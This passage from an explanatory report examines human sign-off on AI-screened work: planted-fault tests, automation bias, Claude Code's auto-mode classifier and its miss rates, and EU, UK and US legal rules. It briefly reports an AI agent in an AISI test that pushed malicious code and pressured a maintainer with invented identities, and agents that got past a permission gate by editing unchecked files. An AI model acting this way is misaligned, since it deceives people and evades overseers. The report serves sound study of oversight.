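The organisation can run the experiment without lying to anyone by telling reviewers in advance that it will withhold some results and why. It should not label an item unscreened when the screen has passed it, because reviewers who discover one false label may stop believing the true ones.

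### Reviewers who feel tricked

Secret tests can damage trust. Inside Higher Ed quotes a book about American airport officers that describes tests "designed to trip them up" at every part of the job and says regular assessments can lead to paranoia at work. A paranoid reviewer might catch more planted faults just by rejecting more work overall.

Bassetti (2018) spent two years studying an Italian airport and describes in *Airport security contradictions* how a change to threat image projection could escalate workers' resistance. Guards there discussed each projected threat and learned from it together, and they openly showed one another the warning letters they received for poor scores. Once reviewers share what they know about planted faults, the test measures how well that information spreads among them.

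Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors to test people who oversee AI agents, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to evaluate performance. People may also learn to do well on the measure without doing the job better. When someone misses a planted error, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining. A consultant quoted by American Banker recommends sharing the results anonymously with the whole team.

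Reviewers should know that the organisation plants faults and what it does with the results, but not which items are planted. The officers in Buser's study knew that the software was monitoring them, and their scores were still informative.

### Who should run the tests

The managers of a sign-off step have an interest in good results, so someone else should run the tests. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) learned this from covert tests in which its local staff sent people through checkpoints with prohibited items. *TSA Is Taking Steps to Improve Expedited Screening Effectiveness* (Grover 2016), a Senate testimony, reports that an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, and officers at most of them did worse than in the local tests. TSA officials said the contractor's first results appeared to confirm earlier concerns about the secrecy of the local tests. According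 to Defense Daily, a later government audit found that the agency's separate inspections office produced good-quality test results, while the office that ran the checkpoints could not ensure the quality of its own.

Missing data can also hide problems. Grover reported that nearly 14% of airports submitted no threat image projection results in the 2013 fiscal year. An organisation with several review teams should check that all of them are running the tests before comparing their scores.

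Outside testers can also choose faults to get past the reviewers, rather than planting them at random. Good Morning America reported that in 2015 secret government teams got weapons or explosive materials past airport security 95% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with scores from projected images, partly because the teams were testing the whole checkpoint. Still, it suggests that a good score on faults planted at random may not predict how reviewers would cope with deliberately chosen ones.

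### Faults that nobody could have caught

Some planted faults may be impossible to recognise from what the reviewer sees. Before using an item with a planted fault, the organisation should show it to a few experts, tell them what the fault is, and ask whether the evidence in the item reveals it. The mammogram researchers used a similar check.

Suppose 12 of 60 planted faults are unrecognisable and reviewers catch 24 of the other 48. They have caught 50% of the faults they could have caught but only 40% of the total. The 50% figure is a fairer measure of the reviewers, but 40% is the figure to use when estimating how many faults get past review. Catching the 12 unrecognisable faults requires better evidence or a different kind of test, since more careful reading won't expose them.

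Other faults appear only months later, when a loan defaults or a program fails under heavy use, so the organisation should save exactly what the reviewer saw when making each decision. When a fault appears, someone who doesn't know the outcome can examine the saved item and say whether they would have approved it. If the fault was recognisable, the organisation can plant the item in later reviews, as long as nobody adds evidence that appeared after the original decision. It should first run the item through the current screen, which may have changed and may now catch the fault.

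Any count of remaining faults is too low until the late ones appear. An organisation whose faults typically take six months to emerge can't yet know how many it approved last month, but it can use planted faults to measure how well its reviewers were checking.

### Work with no agreed right answer

Some sign-offs depend on a judgement, such as whether a manuscript is important enough to publish. The organisation can still plant unambiguous errors in the manuscript, such as a wrong calculation, but these won't test that judgement.

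In a blind second review, two people review the same items independently, and a useful measure is how often the second rejects an item that the first rejected. If each rejects 5% of items at random, the second will reject only about 5% of the items the first rejected. If the second rejects 40% of them, both are responding to something in the work, although it could be a shared prejudice and not a real weakness. Their overall rate of agreement is less informative, because two reviewers who each reject 5% of items at random will agree 90.5% of the time, and two who approve everything will always agree.

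Withholding the screen's result also works when there is no right answer to check decisions against. Suppose that, among items the screen has passed, reviewers approve 95% when they see "no objection" and 85% when the result is withheld. If chance can't explain the gap, seeing "no objection" is changing their judgement. The experiment can't show which approval rate is better, so the people responsible for sign-off have to read some of the items where decisions differed and decide which standard they want.

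## Arranging the sign-off so that it keeps working

If tests show that reviewers miss most of the faults an AI screen lets through, an organisation can change what it shows them, what it tells them, what it holds them accountable for and what they must do before they approve. It can also send them fewer items or stop asking them to approve any. Most of the relevant experiments used AI marks or AI-written content rather than a silent screen, so an organisation should test any change on its own reviewers.

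### Letting reviewers look first

AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* describes a 2012 Dutch study by Hupse and colleagues. Nine radiologists and three trainees twice read 200 mammograms, 80 of which showed cancer. In one reading, the software marked suspicious areas from the start. In the other, it showed a mark only when a reader clicked on that area.

Readers found 84% of the cancers (67 of 80) when the software's marks were always visible and 91% (73 of 80) when they had to click on an area to see whether it was marked. When marks are always visible, an unmarked area suggests that the software found nothing there. Readers who have to click don't get that reassurance about areas they haven't checked, so they have to do the searching themselves and the software only helps them judge what they find. However, the difference is only six cancers, and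 the totals combine cancers that the software had marked with cancers it had missed, so they don't show how much of the gain came from removing false reassurance.

A simpler version is to show the AI's marks only after the person has finished examining the image. Kunar tested this in 2022 with simulated software, and people missed fewer cancers than when the marks appeared with the image.

At a sign-off step, reviewers could record a provisional decision before they see the screen's comments. This takes longer, because they can't use the comments to decide where to look, and the AI can still sway them. In the trial with 50 analysts, those who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed. But recording the first decision at least lets the organisation see when that happens. The organisation could let reviewers freely change an approval to a rejection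 after reading the AI's comments, but require a second person to agree before a rejection becomes an approval.

Hiding that an item has passed is harder, because reviewers who receive only passed items know that everything in their queue has passed. Boos's journal scheme, which hides only the models' scores, has this weakness.

Hiding the screen's result permanently would mean mixing rejected items in with the passed ones, as in the experiment that hides it for a limited period. In the running example, mixing in all 545 would add about 6% to the reviewers' workload, or about 91 hours at ten minutes an item, and most of that time would go to faults the screen had already stopped. It would also raise the fault rate reviewers see from 0.5% back to 5%, and they would find some of the 95 sound items that the screen rejected by mistake.

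### Warning reviewers about the AI's mistakes

Warnings are easy to add, but mild ones may have no effect. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, trained people with no medical background to find growths in mammograms. Some of the images had red boxes that stood in for the software's marks. In the first experiment, half of the 40 participants read that the boxes greatly helped people find cancer, and the other half read that using the boxes incorrectly was likely to make them miss a cancer. The two groups made about the same number of mistakes.

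A second experiment, with another 40 people, used much stronger messages. One group read that the boxes were accurate and that they should use them. The other read, partly in capital letters, that the boxes were often wrong and that they should ignore them. The group that read the warning missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms when a box appeared on a healthy image. They did just as well as the other group when the box was right.

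But 20 of the 100 cancers had no box, which is the closest equivalent to an AI screen that flags nothing. For these, the strong warning made no significant difference. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it doesn't support the idea that a warning makes people search harder when the software flags nothing. In a third experiment, where only 10% of the images showed cancer, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

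The second experiment also had no group that received a neutral message, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the warning. Part of it may have come from people who believed the praise and trusted the boxes too much. The warning was true in the experiment, where 45 of the 105 boxes were wrong, but an organisation whose screen is right 99.5% of the time when it passes an item can't honestly tell its reviewers that it is often wrong.

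The organization can give reviewers a monthly list of real faults that the AI screen missed, with the part of each item that gave the fault away. This would show reviewers where to look and remind them that the screen fails. Finding those faults would require second reviews.

### Making reviewers answer for their checking

Holding a named person accountable for a decision has had mixed results. In the study of professional pilots, telling the pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. But Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The effect may therefore depend more on what people are accountable for than on whether they are accountable in general.

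Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, ran six experiments with 1,370 participants, 160 of them service employees. They tested what happens when people feel responsible for checking an AI's output, rather than for doing their job well in general. In the first experiment, participants imagined working for a marketing agency that used AI to write four social media posts for a clothing shop. The posts had to give the shop's opening hours and explain its collection service and free shipping on orders over $50. Some participants learned that they were responsible for thoroughly verifying the posts and would have to submit them to a manager and justify their decisions.

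People who felt less accountable for checking were more likely to accept output that contained errors. The effect on complacency was stronger when the task was complex and the workload was high. In another experiment, complacent people were even less willing to check the AI's output when their work depended on other team members. This is worrying for a sign-off that comes between an AI screen and several further approvals.

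The last experiment compared holding people accountable for how they did the work with holding them accountable for the outcome. Complacency was less likely to make people trust faulty output when they were accountable for the outcome. Le and Kunz argue that people who are accountable only for how they do the work can mistake following the steps for checking the work.

The jobs were mostly imagined, and some measures recorded what people were inclined to do rather than faults they had missed. The errors were also in content the AI had written, and nobody was relying on an AI check that had flagged no problems.

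Approvers are also hard to judge by outcomes at a real sign-off step, because faults are rare and many missed ones are never discovered. An approver could rubber-stamp for months and look excellent. Planted faults and blind second reviews provide outcomes much sooner. Scoring should count wrong rejections as well as missed faults, because approvers held accountable only for missed faults can protect themselves by rejecting sound work.

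### Asking for evidence before an approval

Most sign-off systems make approval the easy choice. The Polish job-centre clerks, for example, had to justify changing the computer's category but not accepting it. An organisation can reverse this by requiring one checkable fact for each approval, such as a calculation the reviewer repeated and its result.

The best evidence that this could help comes from an experiment with an AI approver. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do. The same command to clean up a project can delete temporary files in one folder and the only copy of the source code in another. They built a system that first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, then gives the approver a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and which outside connections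 it tried to make. If the approver blocks the command, the system restores the workspace.

The test used 102 tasks in which an ordinary request triggered a tool that secretly damaged files, each paired with a harmless task that had an identical request and commands.

| What the AI approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
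| The same, with effects that the model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The model that acted as approver also predicted each command's effects from the command and the files it mentioned. These predictions prevented slightly more harm than observing the effects did, but with them the approver could not tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. It could approve the dangerous commands' harmless counterparts with any confidence only when it had the observed effects.

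The reports were also short. On a second set of tasks, the median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full record of what the command did. Brevity may matter even more for human reviewers. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers with a full log of earlier steps still approved many forbidden requests. A reviewer probably needs the two or three facts that could change the decision rather than the full record.

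Reviewers can also be asked a specific question that the AI can't answer. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked its coding tool to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the tool tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. It is easy to say yes quickly to "Allow this command?", but answering whether to delete the shared copies too requires knowledge that only the user has.

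If stating evidence adds one minute to each of the 9,455 items in the running example, it takes 158 hours, or 45% of the time that ten reviewers have in a week. Reviewers would soon paste in the same sentence each time. The requirement is realistic only if they receive far fewer items.

### Choosing which items people see

An organisation can send human approvers only the items where a mistake would do the most harm, those whose effects are hard to reverse, or those where the screening result is least certain. It can add a random sample of the rest. Under any of these rules, the AI can clear some work without a person's approval, which the original arrangement did not allow.

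Claude Code's auto mode, in which an AI classifier replaces most permission prompts, sorts actions partly by reversibility. It allows actions that only read files, and it allows edits to files inside the project because the user can review and undo them later. The classifier examines most other actions, including commands. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the tool returns to manual approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also lists actions that no mode approves automatically, such as certain deletions of critical folders, although users can switch off some of those prompts.

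Being able to undo changes helps only if someone notices the damage. Wu and colleagues tested a system that showed an AI agent a summary of its changes after each command and left the agent to reverse any that were harmful. In 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, the agent reversed nothing, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm. Some actions can't be reversed, such as sending a password to an outsider.

Work can also move into the category that nobody checks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* examined 253 actions that changed something, and 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were edits inside the project. When the usual command for a clean-up task was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing files. People do something similar when they split a large payment into several below the approval limit. An organisation should therefore monitor how much work enters the unchecked category,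 as well as how many faults that work contains.

Sending people the uncertain items can work well if the screen marks which ones they are. Anthropic's classifier has a quick first stage and a slower second stage that rechecks only what the first flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions, the first stage flagged 8.5%, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user authorised, the first stage missed 6.6%, and the two together missed 17%.

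The second stage must therefore have cleared about 10% of the dangerous actions after the first had flagged them. If people reviewed everything that the first stage flagged and the second cleared, they would see about 8% of ordinary actions and more than half of the dangerous ones that now get through. Auto mode doesn't include this review. The estimate also rests on about five cases, because there were only 52 dangerous actions. Many organisations have a screen that produces a score, and they could make the same calculation.

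The AI screen's reported uncertainty should not be the only basis for choosing which items a person checks. A misaligned screen could pass a faulty item on purpose and report no uncertainty about it. Rules based on the amount of money involved or on who would be affected don't depend on the AI's judgement. Neither does a random sample, provided something other than the screen draws it. A small sample stops very few faults, but it can reveal that the unchecked work has got worse.

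### The case for removing the human step

Anthropic made auto mode the default for many of its customers in August 2026, mainly because the testers in its trial had refused far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier blocked. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched the checks off or told the tool to stop asking about commands, so for them the alternative to the classifier was often no check at all.

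Anthropic's data from real use also favoured the classifier. The company used a model to grade flagged sessions for harm on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The rates given earlier, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, are for unrequested harm scoring 7 or higher. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. If those systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have had the higher rate of harmful sessions overall. Users also chose their mode, and if they already used manual approval for sensitive work, as Anthropic's documentation now recommends, the manual sessions would have been more dangerous to begin with. The data is some evidence for the classifier, but it can't show that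 switching modes caused the difference.

Outside testers have also tried the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent with hidden instructions succeeded against any of three models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks at all.

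Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well but soon do a poor job (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He compares them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after enough false ones. He instead proposes "accountability end to end", in which each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions, the logs record whom it acted for, and that person remains responsible for what it does.

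Hembree points out that Amazon sells services for running AI agents and would benefit if customers stopped checking each action. Brandwine's argument also rests more on analogy and experience than on measurement, although the decline he describes fits Anthropic's trial, in which testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene".

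### The case for keeping a person

Independent tests have found that the classifier misses many unauthorised actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on requests that made the user's aim clear but left open exactly what the agent could touch or how much damage it could risk. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). Even among the 160 actions the classifier examined, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the permitted ones.

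Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on their own tasks. It let harm occur in 14.8% of 682 tasks set in realistic projects, and in 62.7% of the tasks with hidden damage. When they replaced the classifier with their evidence-based approver, those figures fell to 10.0% and 6.9%. They used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic's customers use.

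Neither study gave the same tasks to people. A person who saw only the command would also have missed the hidden damage, so Wu's results support giving the approver better evidence, whether the approver is a person or an AI. The ambiguous requests are a stronger reason to have a person approve, because the user who made the request knows what they meant, though they still have to read the prompt.

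Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on. Amazon also added reviews by senior engineers after a series of incidents linked to AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident had directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent took from an outdated internal page. The extra reviews are consistent with Brandwine's view. The Executive Brief's *Amazon Security’s Eric Brandwine says humans in the loop fail* describes his objection to approvals in a tight, repeated loop, and a senior engineer's review of a major change is a different kind of task.

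Removing the sign-off can also remove the person who answers for the decision. To prevent this, Amazon's model assigns every agent a named owner. But an owner who never sees the work can do little except take the blame when it goes wrong. Keeping a rubber stamp doesn't solve that problem either. Hembree reports that IBM has called putting humans in the loop "liability laundering". To be meaningfully accountable, the owner needs the power to narrow what an agent may do and regular evidence about the faults that get through.

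In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent proposed malicious code to a real public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the maintainer refused and that AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agent had internet access, and AISI had deliberately switched off some of its safeguards.

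According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the maintainer had help from a student outside the project, who had warned that the code was malicious. When the agent's accounts disputed this, the student began to doubt it, then tested the code in an isolated environment, examined it with help from an AI model, and confirmed that it was malicious.

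The incident shows that human review can stop an AI that is actively trying to get a harmful change approved, but it is little evidence of how often review would do so. The maintainer was responding to a warning, which a reviewer of screened work usually doesn't have. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

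The evidence for replacing human approvers is strongest where they approve long runs of small actions and see little more than a line of text. It is much weaker where they make a few important decisions and have the time and means to investigate them, because Anthropic's trial didn't test those. It may also be weaker outside software. Reid and colleagues note that AI agents do well at programming partly because programs can be tested and errors show up quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified person to assess it.

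### Redesigning the 10,000-item example

In the running example, ten reviewers have a total of 350 hours a week for the 9,455 items that the screen passes, or 2.2 minutes per item. Suppose that their review catches 20% of the 50 faults, and that a fault causes an average loss of $10,000. The reviewers then prevent $100,000 of losses a week and sign off on the faults that cause the other $400,000.

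Now suppose the losses are uneven. Ten of the faults are in items with high stakes or hard-to-reverse effects, and these faults cost $38,000 each. The other 40 cost $3,000 each. The organisation sorts the items before they reach anyone.

| Items that the screen passed | Number | Faults | Human check | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes or hard to reverse | 1,000 | 10 | 12 minutes for every item | 200 |
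| Others that the screen found doubtful | 500 | 15 | 10 minutes for every item | 83 |
| The rest | 7,955 | 25 | 10 minutes for a random 200 | 33 |

This leaves about 33 hours for planted faults, blind second reviews and questions to authors. A high-stakes item goes through these steps:

1. The reviewer reads the item without the screen's comments, but with a short summary of what will happen if it goes ahead.
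2. The reviewer answers one question that the screen can't, such as whether the customer really asked for the change.
3. The reviewer records a provisional decision and one fact that someone else could verify.
4. The screen's comments appear. The reviewer can now reject the item, but needs a colleague's agreement to withdraw an earlier rejection.

Suppose that the longer checks catch 60% of the high-stakes faults and half of the others that reviewers see.

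| Result each week | Quick look at everything | Redesigned sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes faults stopped | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| All faults stopped | 10 of 50 | About 14 of 50 |
| Faults that go ahead in "the rest" | 20 of 25 | Nearly 25 of 25 |
| Losses from faults that go ahead | $400,000 | About $249,000 |

The redesign saves about $151,000 a week with the same ten people, although it stops only about four more faults. It also gives reviewers a higher share of faulty items, about one in 60 in the first two groups, compared with one in 189 before.

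The catch rates are assumptions, but the result doesn't depend much on them. About 85% of the possible losses are in the first two groups, so the redesign does better than the quick look as long as the longer checks catch more than about 23% of the faults in the items that people see. The result depends far more on the sorting. If the organisation can't tell which items are risky and in effect picks 1,700 at random, those items will contain only 18% of the faults, and even perfect reviewers would catch fewer than the quick look does.

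About 7,750 items a week now go ahead on the AI's judgement alone. The organisation should record them that way, without a reviewer's name, and make one manager responsible for the rule that lets them through. If it is unwilling or not allowed to do this, it needs about 45 reviewers to give every item ten minutes.

The random sample will normally turn up about one fault every three weeks. If the screen started missing five times as many faults, the sample would turn up about six in four weeks. The manager should then send that group of items back to human reviewers until someone finds out why.

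## What the law requires of a human who signs off

The kind of work partly determines whether an organisation may drop a human sign-off or keep one that checks very little. Most laws on human review of automated decisions protect people from decisions made about them using their personal data, such as refusals of jobs or loans. These laws usually don't cover a change to a computer program. Where they do apply, a signature alone isn't enough, and the organisation may have to show that the person who signed could have decided otherwise and really examined the case.

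### Meaningful involvement under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

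A decision can count as "solely" automated even if a person signs it. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, this happens when staff routinely apply a computer's results without any actual influence on the outcome. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also tell organisations to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

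These legal requirements set no minimum review time or catch rate. A reviewer with full authority, the right training and a complete file can still miss nearly every fault. The "actual influence" requirement is the closest to a performance test, but a reviewer who rejects 2% of items at random also influences the outcome.

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged signs of fraud, and it said that employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that their involvement was not much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before the decision. The case differs from sign-off on AI-screened work because the employees were confirming an adverse finding rather than approving something that a screen had passed.

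### When a score counts as the decision

In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a company that doesn't make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency for details. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the outline of its method, but said the weight it gave each piece of information was a trade secret. It also argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

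The Court treated the score itself as the decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and found that the calculation was profiling, a form of automated processing. It also found that the score significantly affected OQ because, according to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led lenders to refuse consumer loans in almost every case. Calculating a score is therefore an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

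The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as an automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the explanation required for such decisions, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to give it. The Court left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

The Court gave no figure for "draws strongly". It also did not hold that every score is a decision, so a score that a lender weighs against other evidence may not count as one. That depends on how the recipient uses the score in practice, regardless of who decides under the contract between the two companies.

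### The EU AI Act and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

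Few laws name automation bias so directly, but making reviewers aware of it does little to prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias. A supplier might satisfy the clause with a warning in the manual, which probably wouldn't change how many faults reviewers catch.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people must separately verify it, with an exception for some police, migration and border uses. Separate checks keep the second person from relying on the first. But both people know the system has found a match, so both could still defer to it.

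These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, says most global companies will have to comply by December 2027, and complains that nobody has said exactly how to comply, how the authorities will enforce the duty, or who the overseer should be.

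### The United Kingdom's 2025 reform

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new rules, in force since February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The government can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

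The reform also made it easier to automate decisions. Organisations no longer need one of the three narrow exceptions unless the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. An organisation whose reviewers add nothing now has less reason to keep them for legal cover, because it can often automate the decision openly and provide these safeguards.

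In guidance on AI written before the reform, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office said that for review to be meaningful, reviewers should weigh up the AI's recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority to go against it. If they routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. In its material on AI audits, it suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation feeds in misleading data that a reviewer ought to disagree with. This is close to planting faults, and the suggestion gives organisations some official support for using the results as evidence.

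### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado goes further by making the organisation prove that the human review was independent. Its new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) sets out the two-part test for material influence. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending.

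The notice offered two versions of the first part. Under one, an output would fall outside the law only if its effect was trivial or incidental. The other would also allow this if independent information played a significantly larger role. The October draft used the second version, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's response, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

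The attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, 2026. They presume that a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or during that decision, according to the adopted text quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). In the rules' example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the interviews and the work-sample review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

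Relevant evidence includes the following:

- The person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review and enough knowledge of the subject.
- The employer made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

The August proposal listed nothing about time. The later addition of time matters for a busy sign-off step. The ten reviewers in the running example have 2.2 minutes for a check that takes ten minutes, and their employer's staffing records would show the shortfall.

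One of the August versions also accepted proof that the reviewer had recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's output. A different version was chosen in October, but a time-stamped provisional decision should still be good evidence of independent review.

Crenshaw objected that the October draft applied the presumption when the tool's output was "consistent with the outcome". The presumption would then apply to a trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as an accurate tool, so Crenshaw argued that the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". Crenshaw is right about the statistics, because even a perfect reviewer would agree with a good tool almost every time. But the presumption only decides who has to produce evidence, and the employer, unlike the rejected candidate, has the records. Staney also notes that the presumption settles only whether the law covers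 the tool, not whether anyone discriminated.

If the law covers the tool, a rejected candidate can ask for a human to review the decision. The employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in the review. That ban may be hard to enforce. McClune cites a 404 Media report that OpenAI contractors hired to grade its models' answers lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

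As of December 3, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and employers get 60 days to correct a violation. A court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules.

California's rules start on the same day but treat the reviewer differently. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the rules cover a tool only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who meets all three conditions takes the tool outside California's rules, whereas in Colorado the employer would use the same review as evidence to rebut a presumption.

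### Whether these rules reach a silent screen

None of these rules has an AI screen mainly in mind that can reject but never approves. They apply to it unevenly.

| Rule | Does it cover approvals after the screen's silence? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the approval significantly affects a person and nobody meaningfully reviewed it |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Probably, for high-risk uses, if the screen's decision to pass an item counts as its "output" |
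| UK reform | Yes, on the same conditions as the GDPR, since the test looks at the reviewer's involvement |
| California | Possibly, if passing an item counts as output and the reviewer doesn't analyse it |
| Colorado | Uncertain, and the main rights arise only after an adverse outcome |

Colorado's August proposal covered output that a decision-maker reviewed and output "used to screen data made available to the decision-maker". The second phrase describes a silent screen almost exactly. The passages that Staney quotes from the adopted rule mention only output that the employer reviewed. An organisation with a silent screen would therefore need to check whether the final rules keep the screening clause. Without it, the organisation could argue that the rules don't cover its screen because its reviewers saw no score or recommendation.

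The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the state's law as covering predictions, classifications and other outputs generated from personal data. Sorting applications into "stop" and "pass" is a classification, even if the reviewer sees only those that pass. The law excludes tools that solely organise or route information for human review, but a tool that permanently stops some applications does more than that.

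The psychology supports a broad reading of Article 14. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) defines the bias to include following a system's alert, or relying on the absence of one, without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. If EU regulators read Article 14 the same way, a supplier would also have to help reviewers avoid relying too heavily on the absence of an alert.

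SCHUFA's reasoning is harder to apply to AI-screened work. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers draw strongly on the screen's result, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything that passes the screen. A court would need to know whether the reviewers would have decided differently without that result. An organisation can test this by withholding the result for some items.

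A bigger obstacle is that the person best placed to complain usually has no reason to. Someone whose loan application was wrongly approved is unlikely to demand a human review. The people harmed by a missed fault may be the lender's other customers, a new employee's patients or the users of a faulty program, and these laws give them few rights over the decision. They would have to rely on other law, such as negligence, professional rules or the wording of a contract, as Cigna's patients did.

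The screen's rejections are much more open to legal challenge. Suppose the 10,000 items in the running example were applications from people in the EU. The screen would reject 545 of them, including 95 sound ones, with no person involved. If refusal had significant effects, Article 22 would apply directly. Letting the AI reject but not approve may protect the organisation from bad approvals, but it leaves human reviewers out of the decisions for which these laws most clearly require them.

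### Green's and Elish's objections

Some critics think that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and knowing when to overrule it. Green also argued that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who has the final say, even if that person changes very little.

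The first argument is well supported where people approve long runs of similar items, but it is too strong as a general rule. Doctors added information to a risk score in Alur and colleagues' study, and the law students who reviewed debt cases corrected most of their AI assistant's mistakes. The second argument holds even if people sometimes succeed, as long as a regulator or a customer accepts the existence of a reviewer as proof of a check. The older guidelines on authority and competence make that fairly easy.

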